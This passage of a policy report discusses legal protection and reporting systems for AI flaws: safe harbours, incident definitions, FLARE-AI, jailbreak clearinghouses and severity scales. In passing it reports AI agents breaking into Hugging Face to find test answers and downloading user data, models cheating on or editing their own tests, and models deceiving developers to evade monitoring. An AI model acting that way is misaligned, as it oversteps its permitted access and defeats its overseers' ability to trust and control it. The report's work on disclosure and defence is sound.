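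### Safe harbours that name AI research

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Most were written for conventional software. IBM (2025), for example, protects good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", a phrase also used in the Justice Department's policy. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models gave outside testers comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged such testers.

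HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour specifically for AI research on 20 January 2026. It covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a researcher doesn't have to argue that a biased answer is a security flaw. According to HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts it promises to:

- waive any of its terms of service that would get in the way of the research;
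- bring no legal action and make no report against the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections;
- confirm that the research was in good faith, on request, if somebody else takes legal action.

The researcher must try to avoid harm, must not withhold findings to extract payment, and must not use the work to build a competing product. The promise covers only research reported to the company while the programme is active. It might not cover an academic who publishes statistics on bias without telling the company first.

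Companies must opt in to this safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one for security research by default in every new programme. Adopting the AI version does not change what a programme accepts, so a company can promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to investigate or reward it.

The laboratories' own arrangements are narrower or more selective. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it, defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. It supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing. Because the 2025 version excluded adversarial testing of models, it offered little protection to people studying Claude's answers. Anthropic's separate bounty for universal jailbreaks does invite adversarial testing, within the program's rules.

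OpenAI selects outside testers for a red-teaming network and commissions them to look for failures. Some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Both give permission to particular people, not to everyone who tests in good faith.

An older proposal, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, would have gone further than HackerOne's safe harbour by protecting good-faith researchers from losing their accounts. HackerOne's statement does not mention accounts. The proposal asked companies to make this technical promise alongside a legal one, and both would cover any flaw, including every kind of output that a company's terms prohibit. A company that waives a term should not suspend a researcher for breaking it, but an automated system that detects hundreds of suspicious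 prompts may suspend them anyway.

A company cannot promise how a prosecutor will act, but its safe harbour can still matter in a criminal case, because both the CFAA and section 1201 depend partly on whether the person had permission. HackerOne's safe harbour describes the research as "authorized activity", which would be useful evidence for the defence.

### A data leak and a biased answer in the same product

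Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a health chatbot for its customers, built on a model from an AI laboratory. A researcher opens an ordinary account and describes the same chest pain 400 times, changing only the patient's age and sex. The chatbot usually tells men to call an ambulance and often tells women to rest. One reply also contains another customer's prescription, so the researcher repeats that prompt to check whether the leak is real.

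| | The leaked prescription | The biased advice |
|---|---|---|
| Access under the CFAA | Repeating the prompt deliberately seeks data that the researcher has no right to see | The researcher sees only answers to their own questions |
| Justice Department policy | The part on security research fits the repeated test | Only the part on contractual breaches clearly helps |
| Section 1201 | Ordinary prompts are probably not circumvention; the security exemption would require permission to test the service | Ordinary prompts are probably not circumvention; no exemption clearly applies |
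| Typical vendor policy | Accepts the report | May refuse it or not mention it |
| Safe harbour limited to security | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| Safe harbour for AI research | Applies if the researcher reports the leak | Applies if the researcher reports the bias |

The researcher is better protected when testing for access to strangers' prescriptions than when testing for biased advice. Looking at the prescriptions is riskier and more like hacking, but prosecutors have a policy written for such tests and vendors want to hear about the flaw. Testing for biased advice invades nobody's privacy and could uncover advice that might kill someone. Criminal charges over that test are unlikely, so the main danger is that the pharmacy closes the researcher's account or sues for breach of its terms, which may prohibit automated questions and invented symptoms.

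The word "solely" complicates even the stronger case, because the researcher came to study bias and so was not there only for security research when the leak first appeared. A charge is improbable because the researcher found the leak by accident. Before repeating the prompt, the researcher would be wise to treat the leak as a separate investigation, record the purpose of that investigation, look at as little data as possible and report the leak promptly.

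If the pharmacy has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour, the researcher can report both findings under the same promise. But the laboratory that supplied the model has made no such promise, and HackerOne says a company cannot authorise research on someone else's AI system. This limit matters most for the biased advice, because its cause may lie in the model. To check, the researcher would have to put the same 400 questions to the laboratory's model directly, under a different contract and perhaps without any safe harbour.

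## Should the definitions be widened, or should AI failures have their own?

Lawmakers could widen the security definitions to cover other kinds of harm, or leave them alone and write separate ones for AI. Either approach could protect a researcher who finds biased medical advice and a laboratory that wants to warn others about a chemical weapons jailbreak. Some legislatures have already defined AI incidents, meaning events that have happened, but not AI flaws.

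### Three legal definitions of an incident

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require an attacker or any damage to a computer. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

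California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which appears in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), uses the term "critical safety incident". An analysis by the California Assembly lists what the term covers:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
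- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury.
- A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. Only the law's item on deception can apply when nobody has been harmed.

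Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a "covered cyber incident" is a substantial cyber incident at a covered company in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The company must report it to CISA within 72 hours, and any ransom payment within 24 hours, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its autumn 2025 and May 2026 targets for the rule, which Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) described as still unfinished on 21 September.

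The three laws apply differently to the intrusion at Hugging Face and to an imagined crime in which a user jailbreaks a chatbot, follows its advice on making a poison and kills two people.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" | CIRCIA "covered cyber incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into Hugging Face to find test answers | Probably not, because the known harm was to data and credentials | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, since nobody was hurt | Possibly, if Hugging Face is a covered company and the harm was substantial |
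| A jailbroken chatbot helps a user poison two people | Yes, because the system indirectly led to deaths | No, because there were too few victims and no loss of control | No, because no computer system suffered |

Whether the intrusion fits the EU definition depends on details that have little to do with how alarming it was. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from another company, which could breach European data protection law and so fit the definition better. Either developer might also argue that the exemption for research and testing covers the intrusions, although the agents were on the live internet.

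Whether a definition covers the poisoning depends heavily on its threshold. If the poison killed 60 people, California's law would apply if the model had provided expert help with a chemical weapon, but not if similar information was publicly available from a source other than an AI model. If the user instead obtained ransomware and shut down a hospital, CIRCIA could require the hospital to report the attack, but the hospital would probably not know about the jailbreak. California's law might not apply even if the damage exceeded $1 billion, because a human criminal directed the attack.

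All three laws mainly cover harm that has already occurred, whereas a vulnerability or cyber threat indicator can be useful to know about before anyone is harmed. If a researcher finds the poison jailbreak and tells the developer before anyone uses it, there is no incident to report under any of the three definitions. A laboratory that finds its model cheating on tests also has no incident to report, unless the cheating involves the kind of deception that California's law describes. California does collect some earlier information, because large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But none of the three incident definitions could simply replace the definitions of a vulnerability or an indicator.

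### A duty to report is different from protection for reporting

The 2015 Act protects companies that choose to share information, but it does not require anyone to report an incident, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes. California's law, by contrast, requires a developer to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

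Such reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to matters such as trade secrets and national security, according to the California Legislature's text. The law does not give a developer immunity for telling a rival about the same incident, so most of the legal uncertainty about sharing between companies remains.

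CIRCIA imposes a duty to report and also shields companies from lawsuits over submitting a report. A law for AI failures could do the same, which would compel reports from companies that would rather stay silent and help those that want to report but whose lawyers object.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping reporting separate from information sharing. In its view, reporting should be a formal response to a defined event, while sharing should be continuous and voluntary, and should cover near misses and other early signs of trouble. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report. For example, a laboratory might learn from a rival at a group meeting that a jailbreak of its own model had led to a death in France. That knowledge could start a reporting deadline that the laboratory would not have faced if it had not attended.

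The Forum's members would have to comply with any new duties, so they have an interest in narrow ones. But the intrusions of 2026 support its warning about short deadlines, since Anthropic changed its explanation of what its models had done two months after first publishing it. An early report should probably contain only the facts of the event and leave the cause for later. A brief notice in July would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a careful account in October.

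The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature a report every year from 1 January 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report will be the first public test of California's system. If it contains very few incidents, that may only reflect how much harm the definition requires.

### What an amendment to the 2015 Act could cover

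*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes one of the more specific cases for amending the Act. It accepts that the Act may already protect some information sharing about AI, but argues that companies share less because they cannot tell which problems it covers. The official guidance on the Act could reduce this doubt without a new law, but the Department of Homeland Security did not mention AI when it updated that guidance in November 2025.

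CNAS proposes amending the Act to expressly protect indicators of distillation, such as unusual query patterns, abuse of the interface that programs use to reach a model, and coordinated attempts to extract its answers. The amended Act would also expressly cover defensive techniques and procedures. These additions would settle whether the Act covers warnings about a rival that collects a model's answers through thousands of accounts, but they would not extend protection to warnings about the chemical weapons jailbreak or the model that cheats on tests.

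Congress could protect the jailbreak warning by adding to the definition of a security control any measure that keeps an AI model from helping someone cause mass casualties. This small change to the text would have a large effect, because the items on methods and vulnerabilities both depend on that definition. A method of defeating the nerve-agent filter would then be an indicator, just as a method of defeating a login page is.

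An amendment for the cheating model would be harder to write. A clause covering any harmful tendency in an AI model would include the film classifier that is biased against India. A narrower clause could cover a model's tendency to enter or damage other people's systems without authorisation. It would protect a warning about the agents behind the 2026 intrusions, including what their developer had learned from training records and simulations. It would still exclude a model that only edits its own tests. That loss would be small, because a laboratory can usually publish such a finding safely.

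Some renewal bills would modernise the Act and others would extend it unchanged, but none had advanced when CNAS wrote in March 2026. CNAS also acknowledges that the Act has critics. Senator Rand Paul has tried to remove its liability protections, so a broader definition would widen the protections he opposes and could make a long renewal more difficult. When Congress passed the Act, other critics worried about how much information companies could give the government. CNAS replies that a decade of practice has largely resolved those concerns.

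There is little evidence that amendments would increase sharing. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who estimated that letting the Act expire would reduce the flow of threat information by "maybe an 80 to 90 percent". But Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change without a long-term renewal. Clarifying the definition should still help a small company whose lawyer has to decide quickly, because the lawyer could rely on the text instead of an argument about what it might mean.

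### FLARE-AI, a single form for AI flaws

Changing the Act would not help a researcher who has found a flaw and does not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they differed in almost every respect. OpenAI's security bounty form had 7 fields, while MITRE's had 53. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Most collected the model's name but not how the researcher had accessed it, even though a developer may need to know whether a flaw appeared on its own website or inside another company's product.

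The researchers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Those who file reports wanted a short form, and those who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. FLARE-AI is an open-source attempt to satisfy both. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
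2. If the flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and stops the normal submission, because even sending evidence may be a crime.
3. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, though a full report can have up to 30.
4. The software produces a report that other programs can read. The reporter can download it and do nothing else, or have FLARE-AI send it to selected developers, security agencies and databases.

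FLARE-AI's most important difference from the security catalogues is its definition of a flaw, which is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy. The policy clause of the CVE definition begins the same way but requires a "security policy", while the policy in FLARE-AI can concern "the safety, security, or other undesirable effects" of using an AI system. People can therefore report a way around a ban on advice about pathogens without anyone first having to decide whether the ban is a security policy.

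Researchers can therefore use the same form to report a biased answer, a jailbreak or a tendency to cheat. A researcher whose jailbreak works on eight models from five developers can describe it once and send it to all five. The pharmacy researcher could send the finding about chest pain to both the pharmacy and the laboratory that supplied its model.

FLARE-AI does not make those companies respond, and it gives the researcher no immunity. Longpre and colleagues write that legal safe harbours "remain essential". They also describe the system as a tool for coordination, not for meeting legal duties, so a developer cannot use it to file a report with the EU's AI Office.

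The form's evaluation is at an early stage. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. This is good evidence that the form became easier to use. Longpre and colleagues did not test whether it leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination, which they leave for future work. They also consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

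### Someone to receive the reports

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mainly criticizes what happens after a researcher reports a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for jailbreaks related to such weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure. A researcher who signs one may be unable to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

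Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to fill this gap. It would accept reports year-round, rate them by a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has done similar work for conventional software since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both writers know the problem first-hand but are not neutral observers.

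Anthropic's programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 shows that less secrecy is possible. Researchers do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may tell other affected companies. However, the programme pays nothing and does not cover chemical or biological weapons.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead recommends an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Other industries already have such centres, through which companies and government agencies exchange warnings about attacks. Palo Alto Networks supports the proposal because it would build on systems that security teams already use. The centre was still a proposal when CNAS wrote about it in March 2026. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave named FLARE-AI, not the AI-ISAC, as an early step towards their clearinghouse.

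An AI-ISAC would not remove the need to settle the definitions. CNAS notes that the existing sharing mechanisms depend on the 2015 Act. If members used the centre to exchange a jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons, the Act would protect them no better than if they had emailed it to one another. The centre's founders would also have to decide whether researchers and small start-ups could join, because the existing private channels serve them least well.

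### How severe is a jailbreak?

Both a clearinghouse and a sharing centre would need a way to separate urgent reports from trivial ones. The restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen without one. Researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly got the model to provide information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic called this a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", whereas the government emphasised the credibility of the partner who had reported it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether.

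Several groups have since proposed or developed scales. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed one in November. Resilient Cyber describes an older project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software risks. AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026.

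| Proposed by | Scope | What affects the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it becomes an attack, and how easily people can find it |
| CNAS | Jailbreaks in general | How many subjects it works on, whether it survives long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the result is, and how many people can use it |
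| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks | Capability gain, scope and ease of deployment |
| OWASP | AI vulnerabilities in general, including data poisoning and agent misalignment | Severity and how easily someone can exploit the flaw |

Anthropic's published draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. People can raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

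Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. The rating changes even though the model's behaviour is identical, because the scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities at a particular time. Its ratings are therefore poor permanent labels for flaws.

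That choice also affects how to judge the Fable 5 dispute. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models reproduced the reported results. Based on those findings, the jailbreak would probably have scored near zero for capability gain, and perhaps CJS-0 overall. Anthropic may have been right, but it also wrote the draft, ran the tests and wanted to sell the model. A rule against lowering the total doesn't help if the scorer underrates a jailbreak on the individual criteria. CNAS would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency do the assessment, reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it on other companies' models.

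Resilient Cyber, whose writer is a founding member of the OWASP project, makes a further criticism based on experience with CVSS, whose base scores describe a flaw in isolation. CISA has stopped using these scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. CNAS's question about agents' tasks accounts for part of this difference. No general scale can account for all of it, because only the company that deploys the model knows what it can access.

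Congress could still use a severity rating in law, by protecting any warning about a jailbreak rated above a certain level. A judge would then not have to interpret "security policy" to exclude jailbreaks that only produce rude poems. But Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, so the chemical weapons jailbreak would have no rating. Congress would need a different scale to set a threshold for that risk.

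### Would wider definitions do more harm than good?

People who would keep the security definitions narrow often worry about noise. Commenters on CIRCIA likewise feared that CISA's proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of minor events, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. This fear is only partly justified for the CVE list. One of the two clearinghouse advocates, Barton-Cooper or Gleave, took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Even a thousand extra records would equal about 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November. Narrow jailbreaks are the bigger problem, because a single model may have an unlimited number of them. A separate register for AI flaws, or a rule that only universal jailbreaks qualify, would keep narrow jailbreaks out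 of customers' vulnerability scanners.

The 2015 Act's immunity covers only the warning about a defect, not the defect itself, which answers another objection, that companies would gain immunity for ordinary product defects. By contrast, SB 3444, a bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 and later backed away from, would have limited developers' liability for mass harm itself.

The objection is stronger against the Act's other protections. Suppose a bank learns that its lending model discriminates against women, and an amended Act counts this as an indicator. The bank could send the finding to the government, which would then have to keep it from the public, and regulators could face limits on using it for enforcement. Congress could avoid this by protecting non-security warnings only from antitrust claims and lawsuits over sharing, while leaving public records law and regulators' powers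 unchanged. Some companies would then share less with the government, but they would have the same protection when they warned one another.

Privacy is a stronger reason for caution. CNAS can fairly cite ten years of experience with the 2015 Act, but mostly with conventional security information, which is much easier to strip of personal details than a chat transcript. A broader definition would let companies share more transcripts despite other privacy laws, and only the Act's own duty to remove personal details would protect users.

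Much of this material is avoidable. Researchers usually find jailbreaks in their own test conversations, and a developer can often reproduce a user's problem with invented details. FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally by default. The material is harder to avoid when a failure appears only in real use, such as when an agent misbehaves after weeks of work for one customer. An amendment could require the customer's consent before the developer shared any transcript, but let the developer describe the behaviour without consent.

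Separate systems risk creating too many registers. Besides the CVE list, a researcher can already report AI problems to AVID, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, MITRE and others. Resilient Cyber warns of a future in which every laboratory and regulator has its own ratings and security teams must translate between them. FLARE-AI makes reporting easier because one form can reach many recipients, but six databases that receive the same report may still create six entries. The databases would need to cite one another's numbers or agree to use a number assigned by one of them. When a flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier, that is the obvious number to use.

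The developer can often act on a record that says a model can be jailbroken or tends to cheat, although the customer usually can't repair the model. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a body able to receive reports is not necessarily able to respond to them. After the Fable 5 report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, as Resilient Cyber reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation confirmed the result.

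Records of AI failures can be useful even when no fix exists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses for incident reports, including discovering new risks, checking whether safety measures work and helping insurers estimate risk. If a company choosing a model for its coding agents knew that one candidate often cheats on hard tasks, it could pick another model or make a person approve the agents' changes. For that purpose, a record should state which version was tested, what access it had and how often the behaviour occurred, because a general warning that a model may misbehave would apply to every candidate.
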